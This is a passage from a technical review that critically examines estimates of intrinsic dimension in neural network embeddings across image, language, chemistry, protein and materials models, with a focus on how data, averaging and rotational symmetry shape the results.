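| ImageNet | 39 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.65 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26 | 0.77 |
| MNIST (digits) | 14 | 0.47 |
| Chest X-rays | 34 | 0.40 |
| Knee X-rays | 26 | 0.65 |
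| Breast MRI | 23 | 0.23 |
| Brain MRI | 21 | 0.40 |
| Bone and joint X-rays | 21 | 0.40 |
| Brain CT | 17 | 0.33 |
| Prostate MRI | 6 | 0.05 |

The average depth of the peak was 0.57 for natural images and 0.35 for medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that medical tasks rely on less abstract features, which a network can extract earlier. But the two groups overlap a lot. ImageNet's peak is at the same depth as those of three medical datasets, and without the prostate scans the medical average would rise to 0.40. The difference in averages persisted at all six training-set sizes they tried, from 500 to 1,750 images.

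The height of the peak correlated with the estimated dimension of the training images' pixels (r = 0.89 across the 11 datasets) and was roughly twice that dimension. Konz and Mazurowski attribute the doubling to the networks not compressing the images to the smallest possible number of coordinates. But even without full compression, a layer can't have a higher true dimension than its input, so the extra height more likely comes from the network spreading existing variation more evenly. Taking the maximum over layers also favours high values.

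The choice of dataset affected the peak intrinsic dimension more than the choice of network did. Average peaks ranged from 6 to 39 across datasets, while the standard deviation across the six networks was between 1 and 9 within each dataset. This is mild evidence that different architectures have similar peaks on the same data, though all six networks are convolutional and come from only two families. One could test whether the training or the evaluation images determine the height of the peak by running photographs through a network trained on chest X-rays, and chest X-rays through one trained on photographs.

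### Different training text, same evaluation text

*Less is More* (2025) separates the two for language models. It took the language model RoBERTa and trained it further on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel. It then compared the original and retrained models on the same three sets of text: unseen MultiWOZ dialogues, Wikipedia and Reddit comments. Only the training data differed between the two models.

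They estimated the dimension around each token by applying TwoNN to its 128 nearest neighbours. On the MultiWOZ text, the average fell by 1.19 standard deviations after the extra training. On Reddit and Wikipedia, the differences were only 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations. The effect of the training data therefore depended on how closely the evaluation data resembled it. Two models with different training sets could have similar estimated dimensions on text that is equally unlike both sets, but different ones on text that resembles only one.

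Another experiment in *Less is More* varied the amount of training data and found that more data went with a lower dimension. Small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 197 (keeping only the remainder after division by 197) from between 10% and 50% of all possible sums. They all soon memorised their training sums, but only those trained on more than 20% learned to solve new ones. In those runs, the dimension on the training sums fell markedly just as accuracy on new sums began to rise. Image models need separate treatment because they are pretrained on far larger and more varied data.

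### More categories or more ways to vary

A dataset can be diverse because it has many categories or because each example can vary in many independent ways. Only the second kind of diversity necessarily raises the local dimension, so more diverse data do not always have a higher intrinsic dimension.

Suppose one dataset consists of ten flat squares with sides of length 1, each containing 1,000 evenly scattered points, with every pair of centres 100 units apart. Another has 10,000 points scattered evenly through a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Ignoring edge effects, the two datasets compare as follows.

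| | Ten two-dimensional sheets | One five-dimensional sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates needed locally | 2 | 5 |
| Typical distance to nearest neighbour | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| Median ratio of second to first neighbour distance | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Participation ratio | about 9 | 5 |

Nearly every point on a small sheet has its two nearest neighbours on the same sheet, so TwoNN gives about 2 whether there are ten sheets or twenty. The participation ratio ranks the datasets in the opposite order, because ten equally distant centres span nine directions. With twenty sheets, the ratio would be about 19. A researcher who used only a linear measure would conclude that the ten sheets were the more complex dataset.

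Adding categories can even lower the overall estimate. If we combine the two datasets, half of the log ratios average 1/2 and the other half average 1/5. The overall average is 0.35, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. This is much lower than the estimate for the five-dimensional sheet alone, even though the combined dataset is more varied.

This changes when there are only a few examples per category. With 10,000 two-dimensional sheets and one point on each, every neighbour is on another sheet, so the estimate reflects how the sheets are arranged. If their centres fill a five-dimensional region, TwoNN gives about 5. The ImageNet estimates above are close to this situation. A random batch of 4,096 images contains about four from each of the 1,000 classes, so most of an image's 30 neighbours belong to other classes. The rise from 15 for water buffalo to 25 for all of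 ImageNet may therefore reflect how the classes are arranged, as well as the different sample sizes.

Spread is another kind of diversity, but the nearest-neighbour estimates don't measure it. *PLDiv* (2026) proposes a new measure of diversity and tests it in a simulation that controls for spread. The simulation raised the number of principal components in a set of 3,000 points from 2 to 32 while holding the total variance constant. The diversity score still rose almost in step with the number of components (r = 0.984). The paper cautions that spread and complexity often change together in real datasets.

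The experiments on real networks fit the distinction between how many categories a dataset has and how many ways its examples can vary. Konz and Mazurowski used two classes in every task, yet the peak intrinsic dimension ranged from 6 to 39. Lee and colleagues kept the vocabulary fixed, and the estimated dimension still fell when they tied word choices together. The same distinction applies to collections of molecules and crystals. A collection can contain many chemical families, or a few structures that bend and stretch in many ways, so counting the families would not predict the dimension of the embeddings.

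## A survey of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins

Edamadaka and colleagues make the most direct claim that intrinsic dimension converges across architectures, based on similar values they got from chemistry models of very different designs. The similarity is probably real, but its size is unclear, and much of it could come from the data and how they processed the embeddings.

### The models

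Most of the models are interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method, gives the same quantities but takes far longer. An interatomic potential learns from many such calculations. It typically assigns a vector to each atom and updates that vector with information from atoms within a few ångströms.

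String models take as input a molecule written as a line of text, such as CCO for ethanol in the common SMILES notation. Protein models take the amino acid sequence, the folded structure, or both. The survey also includes three general language models trained on internet text: Qwen3, GPT OSS and a small version of DeepSeek R1.

The 59 entries break down as follows.

| Kind | Entries | Models |
|---|---|---|
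| Interatomic potentials | 34 | Orb (10), EquiformerV2 (10), MACE (8), eSEN (3), UMA (2), PET-MAD (1) |
| Other chemistry models | 4 | Molformer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT, Geom2Vec |
| General language models | 9 | three models, each with three prompts |
| Protein models | 11 | ESM-2 (3), ESM C (2), ESM3 (2), ProstT5 (2), ESM-IF1, ProteinMPNN |
| Random baseline | 1 | |

The 59 entries include at most 48 separately trained networks; the rest are repeats and a random baseline. Each language model appears three times, once with a long instruction and a SMILES string, once with a short instruction and a SMILES string, and once with a short instruction and a list of atomic coordinates. ESM3 and ProstT5 each appear once for sequences and once for structures. Two MACE potentials also appear twice, with identical parameter counts but different embeddings.

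Not all of them contribute to the claim about dimension, either. Edamadaka and colleagues report dimensions for two collections of molecules and two of inorganic materials, but they used a fifth collection, of proteins, to compare how models arrange their inputs. SMILES describes molecules, not crystals, so the results for materials presumably come almost entirely from interatomic potentials.

### The measurement and the four values

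Edamadaka and colleagues took 50,000 structures from each collection and saved the output of each model's last hidden layer, just before the part that produces the prediction. If a model gave one vector per atom, they averaged the vectors to get one embedding per structure. They divided each embedding by its largest coordinate and applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 50.

| Dataset | Contents | Estimated dimension |
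|---|---|---|
| QM9 | about 134,000 organic molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, in relaxed shapes | about 5 |
| sAlex | a varied sample from about ten million inorganic structures at equilibrium | about 8 |
| OMat24 | over 118 million inorganic structures, including many far from equilibrium | about 10 |
| OMol25 | over 100 million molecular structures, including biological molecules, electrolytes and metal compounds | about 10 |

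A structure is at equilibrium when the forces on its atoms balance, so that the atoms have no tendency to move.

Estimates this low are easier to trust than the estimates of 30 or 40 that are common for image data. For 50,000 points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional sphere, the Levina–Bickel estimate at k = 50 should be about 9.4, so sparse sampling alone causes only a small error. Curvature, noise and uneven density could still cause larger errors.

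### Does chemical variety explain the differences?

Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic dimension rises with the variety of chemical surroundings and shapes in a dataset. The best test of this is to compare sAlex with OMat24. Both draw on the Alexandria database, but OMat24 adds structures with displaced atoms and other deformations. These give the structures more ways to vary, and the estimated dimension rises from about 8 to about 10.

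A rise of two is surprisingly small, though, because a crystal with ten atoms in its repeating unit can vary in 33 independent ways, 27 in the relative positions of its atoms and six in the size and shape of the unit. The rise is probably small because the sample rarely contains two versions of the same crystal. The sample has 50,000 of OMat24's 118 million structures, or one in 2,360. Even if every crystal had 100 versions in OMat24, only about 4% of the sampled structures would have another version of the same crystal in the sample.

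Most near neighbours are therefore different compounds, so the estimate describes how the compounds are arranged and contains little information about how a single compound bends and stretches. A sample with many versions of fewer crystals could give a much higher dimension for the same models.

The rise in intrinsic dimension from 5 on QM9 to 10 on OMol25 is harder to interpret, because OMol25 has larger molecules, more chemical elements and more strained shapes, and any of these could account for it. Measuring the same models on QM9 molecules with displaced atoms would isolate the effect of shape.

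A high dimension also doesn't mean that a model represents the chemistry well. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models miss important information about OMol25, which is unlike most of their training data. Yet the estimated dimension for OMol25 is about the same as for OMat24, which many of the models trained on.

### QM9 without a neural network

QM9 also has a dimension near 5 without a neural network. *Understanding the Structure of QM7b and QM9 Quantum Mechanical Datasets* (Valdés and Tchagang, 2023) describes each molecule by 19 properties from quantum-chemical calculations, such as its energy, its heat capacity and how easily an electric field distorts it. Valdés and Tchagang rescaled the properties to equal variance and applied several dimension estimators with various settings. The 16 results had a mean of 5.1 and a median of 4.5. Maximum likelihood with 100 neighbours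 gave 4.4, and TwoNN gave 4.5.

The individual estimates varied more than those averages suggest. DANCo, which uses angles as well as distances, gave 3.1, 5.6 or 9.0 depending on its settings. The 19 properties amount to roughly a dozen separate quantities, because eight are closely related energies and another is exactly the difference between two others. A different list of properties might have a different dimension.

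Even so, the result suggests a simple explanation for the similar values on QM9. If the molecules vary in about five main ways at this scale, any reasonably faithful description of them should have a dimension near 5. The models would then agree because they describe the same molecules, and their agreement would not show that they have learned the same physics. The two values could also match by coincidence, since the five directions in the table of properties may not correspond to those in the embeddings.

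### Models that disagree

On QM9, the general language models and the random baseline had much higher dimensions than the models trained on molecules and materials. The language models and the baseline make up ten of the 48 entries that are not protein models. The claim of convergence therefore covers models trained on molecules and materials, but not every model that can take a molecule as input.

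The language models' high values have several possible explanations. A SMILES string has features of spelling, such as its length and the placement of brackets, that a chemist would ignore but a language model may keep. The last layer also reflects what a model is trained to predict, which is the next token for a language model and energies and forces for an interatomic potential. When the input is coordinates, the language models may have a more basic problem, since Edamadaka and colleagues describe the resulting embeddings as close to noise. With SMILES strings, however, the language models arranged the molecules much as the string models did, so their higher dimension didn't prevent them from sharing structure.

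The random baseline is harder to interpret. The survey lists it with 1.66 million parameters, which suggests an untrained network, but also refers to "random embeddings", which could mean random vectors unrelated to the molecules. Random vectors would have a high dimension whatever the models had learned, so they would be a weak control. An untrained network would be a much better control because it receives the same atoms as a trained one. If its dimension were higher, that would suggest that training, and not just the input, lowers the value to 5. Ideally, each architecture would be compared with its own untrained version.

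### How narrow is the range?

Edamadaka and colleagues say the dimensions on each dataset lie in a "relatively narrow band". They plot the distributions but don't give a standard deviation, range or other measure of spread, or say how small a spread would count as narrow. A spread of one unit around 5 would be impressive, but a spread of four would be nearly as large as the difference between QM9 and OMol25.

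They also report systematic differences within the range, with invariant embeddings lowest and unconstrained ones consistently higher. The dimension therefore depends to some extent on the architecture. Determining whether the dataset matters more would require dividing the total variation into parts due to the dataset, the type of embedding and a remainder. The survey's data would allow this calculation, but the paper does not include it.

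Many of the models are also closely related. Orb, EquiformerV2 and MACE account for 28 of the 34 interatomic potentials, often as several sizes of the same design. UMA builds on eSEN, so the six model names represent about five separate lines of development. Thirty of the 34 potentials trained on at least one of the same three materials datasets, and 20 trained on sAlex or OMat24, the two materials collections in the dimension comparison.

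How surprising the agreement is depends heavily on the number of independent models. Suppose each model's dimension were equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 12. Thirty-four independent models would almost never all fall within three units of one another, but five would about 7% of the time. Agreement among five families would still be decent evidence, though far weaker than agreement among 34 independent models. The distributions would be more useful with one value per family, or with each family given equal weight.

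The evidence on dimension compares different models at one point in time. Edamadaka and colleagues show that interatomic potentials arrange structures more like the best model does as their energy predictions improve, but they don't report a similar trend for dimension.

### What averaging over atoms hides

Averaging usefully gives the same embedding whether a crystal's repeating unit is listed once or twice, but it also makes some differences between structures much smaller. In a structure with 100 atoms, a distortion that changes the vectors of 20 atoms shifts the average by at most a fifth of the mean shift in those 20 vectors. Differences between compounds can affect every atom and so remain large. The estimator may then miss the distortions, even if they still change the average slightly.

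Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested how much information the average loses. For each structure in a varied collection, they began with the average of the atoms' vectors from PET-MAD, then added statistics on how the vectors differ from atom to atom, from their spread up to eighth order. At each stage they tried to reconstruct the fuller description from the simpler one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is usually the worst, the error was still above 0.3 when they predicted the eighth-order description from the seventh, so the average alone leaves out a great deal.

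Averaging may also make different models look more alike. Chorna and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the same structures for four interatomic potentials. The maps based on averages had loosely similar shapes, but those based on the eighth-order descriptions differed greatly from model to model. Chorna and colleagues didn't estimate intrinsic dimension, so we don't know whether averaging also narrows its range across models. Estimating it from individual atoms' vectors would help answer this.

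Chemical composition is another possible source of agreement. Every interatomic potential receives the atomic number of each atom. If a model gave all atoms of the same element the same vector, its average for a molecule would depend only on the proportions of the elements. QM9 contains five elements, but only four of the proportions can vary independently because they add up to 1. The embeddings of any such model would therefore have an intrinsic dimension of at most 4, whatever its architecture, which is not far from the reported value of 5.

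Real models use more than composition. QM9 includes 6,095 isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms joined in different ways, and a model that used only composition could not tell them apart. But composition could still account for part of the agreement. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) describes a suitable control. It compares how an Orb model and a UMA model arrange 30,005 atoms, and before most of the comparisons it subtracts from each atom's vector the average vector for its element, on the grounds that "agreement that merely reflects the periodic table is not learned convergence". Doing the same subtraction before averaging the atoms' vectors would show how much of the similarity in dimension remains when composition is removed.

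### Normalisation and the choice of layer

Dividing each embedding by its largest coordinate removes its overall size, as dividing by its length would. This can lower the true dimension by at most one, which matters more when the dimension is 5 than when it is 30.

This also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, which dividing by length would not. For example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.75, 1), with length 1.25, but if we first rotate it to (5, 0), it becomes (1, 0), with length 1. A rotation that leaves the network's outputs unchanged could therefore change the estimate. The effect may be small, but repeating the calculation without normalisation would be an easy way to check.

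The last hidden layer is a reasonable place to compare interatomic potentials, since it has the same role in each. Even in that layer, the training task doesn't determine the whole embedding. Chorna and colleagues point out that a model could in principle encode the energy in one coordinate and unrelated information about the structure in the others. The models' embeddings therefore need not have similar dimensions, which is one reason to take the survey's finding seriously despite its weaknesses.

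### Stability from k = 5 to k = 1,000

Edamadaka and colleagues found no significant difference in the Levina–Bickel estimates for seven values of k between 5 and 1,000. The estimates also agreed closely with those from TwoNN, which uses only two neighbours. This suggests that the results don't depend on one particular choice of scale.

However, the distances span a much narrower range than k does. In evenly scattered ten-dimensional data, the 1,000th neighbour is only about 1.7 times as far away as the fifth, and in five dimensions it is 2.9 times as far. For 50,000 points on a ten-dimensional sphere, the estimate would fall only from about 9.6 at k = 5 to 8.7 at k = 1,000. This stability would be expected if the embeddings formed a smooth and evenly filled set.

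Real embeddings are rarely so regular. In the image models that Yu and colleagues studied, the estimate fell steadily as k grew. The estimate could also change with k if the sample contains separate chemical families, since a small neighbourhood may contain only closely related compounds while 1,000 neighbours, 2% of the sample, may include several families. Stable estimates would therefore be mild evidence against strong clustering and against noise that matters only at short distances.

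The strength of this evidence depends on what "significant" means. Plain averaging inflates the estimate by 33% at k = 5 but only 0.1% at k = 1,000, so a set that gives 5.0 at large k would give about 6.7 at k = 5 from this effect alone. Either Edamadaka and colleagues used the corrected average, or another error cancelled the inflation, or they did not count a difference of this size as significant. A plot of the estimate against k for each model would settle the matter.

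### Protein models

Yang, Nam and colleagues (2024) had already reported something similar for proteins in a workshop paper, *Probing the Embedding Space of Protein Foundation Models Through Intrinsic Dimension Analysis*. They compared several widely used models, including ESM-2, which reads amino acid sequences; ESM-IF and ProteinMPNN, which start from a protein's structure; and ProstT5, which handles both. The intrinsic dimensions ($I_d$) of the embeddings were far below the number of coordinates and had "similar $I_d$ scales across models".

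A similar scale is a weaker finding than a similar value, because 6 and 12 could count as the same scale when the embeddings have a thousand coordinates. Valeriani and colleagues also found that estimates ranged from about 5 to 32 across the layers of the largest ESM-2 model, so agreement between models at one layer might not hold at another. The survey is not fully independent of this earlier work, because Yang and Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli co-authored both.

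Yang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) lowered the dimension. This counts against the idea that each protein dataset has a fixed dimension that every good model recovers. A model trained to predict one property may discard variation that a general model keeps, or shrink that variation until the estimator can't detect it.

Shared ancestry among proteins could explain some of the agreement between protein models. Related proteins have similar sequences and structures, so models that use either one may place them close together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes comparing each model with a reference based only on sequence similarity, to see how much of the models' agreement comes from ancestry. Estimates of intrinsic dimension need a similar control, because a dataset with many near-copies of the same proteins could lower the estimate for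 every model. Removing close relatives would show whether the dimensions still agree.

Results for whole proteins are also not directly comparable with results for individual amino acids. *Isotropy and Geometry of Pretrained Protein LMs* (2025) reports that embeddings of single positions in a protein use about 14 dimensions on average across models. That figure comes from an analysis of how evenly the embeddings spread in different directions, which measures something different from a nearest-neighbour estimate on whole proteins.

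### Much higher values for electronic structure

Some estimates for materials are much higher than 10. *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports values of about 65 to 90 for aluminium, water and two alloys. These come from the Levina–Bickel estimator, with between 100 and 1,000 neighbours and two million points per material.

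These values come from a different kind of data than the survey's, where each data point is a learned embedding of a whole structure. Hossain and colleagues took points on a fine grid inside a simulated material and described the atoms around each point with a hand-built list of numbers that encodes each atom's element, distance and direction. The list has 236 numbers for aluminium and 295 for the other materials. A neural network uses it to predict the electron density at the grid point, but they measured the intrinsic dimension of the lists before the network processed them.

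The dimension should be high here, because the materials are hot, so their atoms move in many independent ways, and nothing averages this motion away. The aluminium simulation repeats a block of 32 atoms, and 96 numbers are enough to give the positions of all 32 relative to a grid point, so the true dimension of the aluminium data is at most 96. Estimates somewhat below that limit are plausible, especially since nearest-neighbour methods usually underestimate high dimensions.

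Hossain and colleagues also tried an estimator designed to correct this underestimation. It gave 131 for aluminium and between 196 and 201 for the other three materials. They call these the most conservative estimates, since their argument depends on the dimension being low. But the aluminium estimate is above the limit, so the estimator overcorrected for at least that material.

The estimate also depends on scale. All the grid points in one snapshot of the simulation have the same atoms around them, so only the grid point's three coordinates vary within a snapshot. With a dense enough grid and few enough neighbours, the estimate could fall towards 3. The values of 65 to 90 depend on comparing points across many snapshots.

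These results don't contradict the survey's value of 10 for OMat24. Hot aluminium is chemically much simpler than OMat24's millions of inorganic compounds, but its estimated dimension is many times higher because Hossain and colleagues described the surroundings of individual points in detail. One could measure how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from averaging by running the same snapshots through an interatomic potential and estimating the dimension from both the individual atoms' vectors and their averages.

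## What invariance and equivariance do to dimension

In the survey of 59 models, the estimated dimension depended partly on how each model treats rotations. An invariant embedding stays the same when the molecule rotates, while an equivariant embedding changes in a prescribed way, for example by including vectors that rotate with the molecule. An unconstrained embedding comes from a network with neither property built in.

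### Position, orientation and shape

A molecule of n atoms has 3n coordinates. Three give its position, which usually doesn't affect the output of interatomic potentials because they work with the distances and directions between atoms. Three angles give its orientation, leaving 3n − 6 coordinates for its shape.

| | Two atoms | Three atoms | n atoms, not in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 6 | 9 | 3n |
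| Without position | 3 | 6 | 3n − 3 |
| Without position or orientation | 1 | 3 | 3n − 6 |

Two bond lengths and the angle between the bonds determine the shape of a water molecule, so an invariant embedding could list just these three numbers. An equivariant embedding could list the two vectors from the oxygen atom to the hydrogen atoms, which takes six numbers. An invariant embedding of freely varying water molecules therefore has at most three dimensions, while an equivariant one that loses no information has six.

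The two-atom molecule has only two angles of orientation, because turning it about its own axis changes nothing. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, use the same count to check potentials. When a molecule is in a stable shape, exactly six independent small motions (three shifts and three turns) should produce no restoring force. A straight molecule should have five.

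The same reasoning works for other symmetries. *Augmentation Invariant Manifold Learning* (2022) describes data as a manifold divided into fibres, where each fibre contains all the transformed versions of one example. An invariant map sends a whole fibre to a single point. If M is the set of examples and G is the group of transformations, the dimension that remains is

$$\dim(M/G) = \dim M - \dim G + \dim H,$$

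where H is the set of transformations that leave a typical example unchanged. Rotations in space form a three-dimensional group. For water this gives 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, and for the two-atom molecule it gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Reflections and swaps of identical atoms form finite groups, which have dimension zero, so ignoring them reduces the number of distinct cases but not the dimension.

Bahl and colleagues estimate how much a lower dimension helps learning. With D examples spread over a d-dimensional set, the gaps between examples shrink like D^(−1/d). A network that fits a straight-line approximation around each example makes errors proportional to the square of the gap, so its squared error shrinks like D^(−4/d). To cut that error a hundredfold, a network would need 1,000 times as much data in six dimensions but only about 32 times as much in three. For a molecule with 30 atoms, the reduction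 in dimension is proportionally much smaller, from 87 to 84.

Designers of potentials used to treat invariance as essential. Onat, Ortner and Kermode (2020), in *Sensitivity and Dimensionality of Atomic Environment Representations*, reviewed hand-built descriptions of atoms' surroundings and said that a good one should be invariant, distinguish all different surroundings, and have no more dimensions than it needs to do so. Without invariance, they argued, the training data would have to include an impractically large number of rotated copies. Developers of unconstrained models now use roughly this approach, training on rotated copies. *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (2024) describes the standard practice of giving every structure a new random orientation in each pass through the training data.

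### Orientation has to vary in the sample

The three extra dimensions of an equivariant embedding appear only if the molecules in the sample have different orientations. Suppose every water molecule has its oxygen atom at the origin, one hydrogen atom on the x-axis and the other in the xy-plane. The shape then determines all the coordinates, so the two arrows form a three-dimensional set. The same holds if the orientation varies but is a smooth function of the shape, for example if molecules with longer bonds are turned further. If the molecules turn freely but only within the plane, the arrows form a four-dimensional set. The invariant embedding has three dimensions in all these cases.

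Standard datasets are far from randomly oriented. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, trained a classifier to tell original QM9 molecules from randomly rotated copies. The classifier reached 98.3% accuracy, but could have done no better than 50% if QM9 already contained every orientation equally often. QM9 is probably aligned because the software that generated the molecular shapes can align them by default. The catalyst dataset OC20 was also strongly aligned, probably because its surfaces lie flat in the xy-plane. In rMD17, a dataset of simulated molecules, the degree of alignment varied a lot between molecules.

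This result doesn't establish how many dimensions orientation adds in QM9. Suppose each molecule's orientation were spread evenly over a fraction f of all possible orientations. The best possible classifier would then be right with probability 1 − f/2, so 98.3% corresponds to f = 3.4%. That fraction could include every turn of up to about 50 degrees from the preferred orientation, about any axis, so orientation could still vary in all three dimensions. Lawrence and colleagues likewise caution that a high score shows clear preferred orientations, not perfect alignment. When they applied their own alignment to the molecules, the score rose to 99.9%, so the original alignment seems slightly loose.

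Small groups of neighbouring atoms within QM9 molecules were much less aligned, with a score of 65.9%. The orientation of whole molecules in a dataset can therefore vary little even when the orientation of atoms' surroundings varies a lot. Orientation could then add dimensions to an equivariant embedding of single atoms that it would not add to an equivariant embedding of whole molecules.

Lawrence and colleagues point out that proofs that symmetry helps learning, including a 2023 analysis by Tahmasebi and Jegelka, almost always assume that all orientations are equally likely. They studied linear regression without this assumption and found that training on all rotated copies of the examples still always helps when there are more examples than features. With 100 examples and 60 features, 30 of them invariant, it reduces the average error by a factor of about 3.5. When there are more features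 than examples, it can increase the error, because orientation may be a useful clue to the answer. On QM9, training with random rotations helped or did little harm for nearly all properties, even when the test molecules kept their original alignment.

### The survey's three groups

Edamadaka and colleagues found the lowest dimensions for invariant embeddings, higher ones for equivariant embeddings and consistently higher ones for unconstrained embeddings. They attribute the difference between invariant and equivariant embeddings to the extra rotational information that equivariant models carry.

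The counting argument predicts that invariant embeddings should have the lowest dimension, but not that unconstrained embeddings should rank above equivariant ones. An equivariant embedding that loses no information contains the full shape and orientation, so its dimension is three more than the shape's. An unconstrained network receives the same information and its layers cannot add dimensions, so its embeddings have that same upper limit. If unconstrained embeddings have higher estimates than equivariant ones, either the equivariant embeddings lose information or the estimator detects more of the variation in the unconstrained ones.

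The survey's labels describe the embeddings, which can differ in symmetry from the architectures that produce them. Edamadaka and colleagues call EquiformerV2 a fully equivariant architecture but list all ten of its embeddings as invariant. These descriptions are compatible because an equivariant network can carry scalars alongside vectors, and one can save only the scalars. By these labels, 21 of the 34 interatomic potentials have invariant embeddings, six have equivariant ones and seven have unconstrained ones.

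Four of the six embeddings in the equivariant group come from the "conservative" version of Orb V3, which has no built-in rotational symmetry. Its training includes a penalty, called equigrad, that discourages the predicted energy from changing when the structure rotates. The symmetry is therefore learned and approximate, and it applies to the model's outputs, while nothing forces the hidden layers to change in a prescribed way. By the usual definition these four embeddings are unconstrained, so only the two MACE embeddings in the group are exactly equivariant.

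Six of the seven potentials in the unconstrained group are versions of Orb, so the group's high dimension could be specific to the Orb family. The survey also labels the string models, the general language models and the random baseline as unconstrained. The language models and the baseline, which had very high dimensions on QM9, make up ten of the 21 unconstrained entries for molecules. Including them would raise the group's typical value for reasons that have little to do with rotation.

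### Two MACE models with both kinds of embedding

MACE MP Large and MACE MP Medium are the two MACE potentials that appear twice in the survey, once with an invariant embedding and once with an equivariant one. Both entries for each model have the same training data and number of parameters, 15,847,440 for Large and 1,428,368 for Medium. (The figure for Medium may be a mistake, since it is lower than the figure for MACE MP Small.) Each pair probably comes from a single trained network, with different parts of the last layer saved. These pairs are the cleanest comparison in the survey because almost nothing but the embedding type differs.

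Edamadaka and colleagues plot an estimate for every model on QM9 but do not discuss these pairs. If the invariant embedding keeps all the information about shape, the equivariant embedding's intrinsic dimension should be zero to three higher, depending on how much orientation varies in the sample. On freely rotated QM9 molecules, an estimate near 5 for the invariant embedding could therefore correspond to about 8 for the equivariant one. On perfectly aligned molecules, the two embeddings should have the same true dimension.

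A difference between the two estimates would still need careful interpretation, because the arrows also carry information about shape, such as their lengths and the angles between them. If the invariant numbers leave out some of that information, the equivariant embedding could have a higher dimension even when every molecule has the same orientation. The survey's normalisation also complicates the comparison, because it divides by the largest coordinate, which may be a component of an arrow. Turning the molecule can then change even the invariant numbers in an equivariant embedding.

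Averaging over atoms has the opposite effect. Many crystals look the same after every atom moves to the opposite side of a central point. This operation reverses every arrow but leaves the crystal unchanged, so the average arrow must be zero. Averaging therefore removes all the orientation information in these crystals' arrows, although more complicated equivariant features can survive. The gap between the two kinds of embedding could therefore be smaller for crystals than for molecules, even with random orientations.

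### Why unconstrained embeddings might be higher

One possible reason is that unconstrained models learn the symmetry imperfectly. Hänseroth and Dreßler randomly rotated a cluster of atoms and measured how much each potential's predicted energy changed and how far its predicted forces failed to rotate with the cluster. For architectures with built-in symmetry, both errors are no larger than floating-point rounding error. Models that learn the symmetry from rotated training examples have larger errors, so their predictions still depend on orientation.

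These errors can still be small in practice. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) trained a version of PET, the unconstrained architecture behind the survey's PET-MAD. The median ratio of symmetry error to overall error was 10% for energies and 31% for forces that the network predicts directly. They also measured the symmetry of the hidden layers. They computed each feature's values over a grid of rotations and divided its average squared size into a part that stays constant, a part that varies like the components of a vector, and parts that vary in more complicated ways.

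The energy output was almost entirely constant under rotation, but the last hidden layer still contained a significant share of features with the wrong symmetry for the output, which the final linear step filtered out. This is the layer that Edamadaka and colleagues measured. An unconstrained model can thus predict nearly the same energy for every orientation while its embedding changes when the molecule rotates.

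An image classifier's outputs can also stay the same while its embedding changes. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that added coordinates to an embedding and had the final prediction step ignore them. The predictions stayed exactly the same, but the embedding became much more sensitive to changes in colour and cropping. Testing only a model's outputs therefore cannot establish that its embedding is invariant.

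How much the leftover orientation raises the estimate depends on how far turning a molecule moves its embedding, relative to the distances between neighbouring molecules' embeddings. If the movement is much smaller than those distances, nearest-neighbour estimates will hardly change. We can't tell this from the shares that Domina and colleagues measured, because a feature can have a large average size and still differ little between molecules.

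The training task is another possible explanation. The direct versions of Orb V3 predict forces straight from the last layers, and forces rotate with the molecule, so those layers need to encode orientation. The conservative versions calculate forces from changes in the energy, which doesn't depend on orientation. The survey contains four pairs of direct and conservative Orb V3 models with the same training data and settings, and nearly equal parameter counts. Comparing dimensions within these pairs would avoid most differences between model families, although the conservative versions also have the equigrad penalty. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the conservative versions arrange QM9 molecules much more like MACE and EquiformerV2 than the direct versions do.

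Random noise in the embeddings is a less likely explanation, because it would raise the estimate most for the smallest neighbourhoods, and the survey found no significant change between 5 and 1,000 neighbours. Models also differ in width, depth and how evenly they spread variation over their coordinates, and any of these differences could change the estimate without involving rotation.

### A test with random rotations

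One could distinguish between these explanations by estimating the dimension of each model's embeddings before and after giving every structure its own random rotation.

| Embedding | Expected change after random rotations |
|---|---|
| Invariant | None, apart from rounding errors |
| Equivariant | A rise of up to three if the structures were aligned before |
| Unconstrained, sensitive to orientation | A rise of up to three if the structures were aligned before |
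| Unconstrained, higher for other reasons | Little or none |

These limits apply to the true dimension, so an estimate could rise by somewhat more. If the original structures already had varied orientations, rotating them again would not change the estimate, and a model that is sensitive to orientation would look insensitive. The experiment should therefore also include a version in which every structure is aligned by the same rule, which should lower the estimate if orientation contributes to it.

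A further check is to average each unconstrained embedding over many rotations of the same structure, which makes it nearly invariant. If the estimated dimension then fell to the level of the invariant models, orientation would explain the gap. If the gap remained, it would have another cause. The analysis by Domina and colleagues includes this average, so their method provides most of what the check requires.

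It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test. Edamadaka and colleagues do not report one. Domina and colleagues come close by measuring hidden features across rotations, but they report the size of the features, not their dimension. The experiment would need no new training, only a few more passes through public models. Until someone runs it, the cause of the higher dimension of unconstrained embeddings is not established.

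### Particle collisions, where the count is known

Chemistry datasets have no known true dimension to compare with the estimates. Particle physics offers a better comparison, because basic laws determine the number of free variables in a collision. Bahl and colleagues trained networks to predict the squared amplitude, which determines how likely a collision is to produce particular particles with particular momenta.

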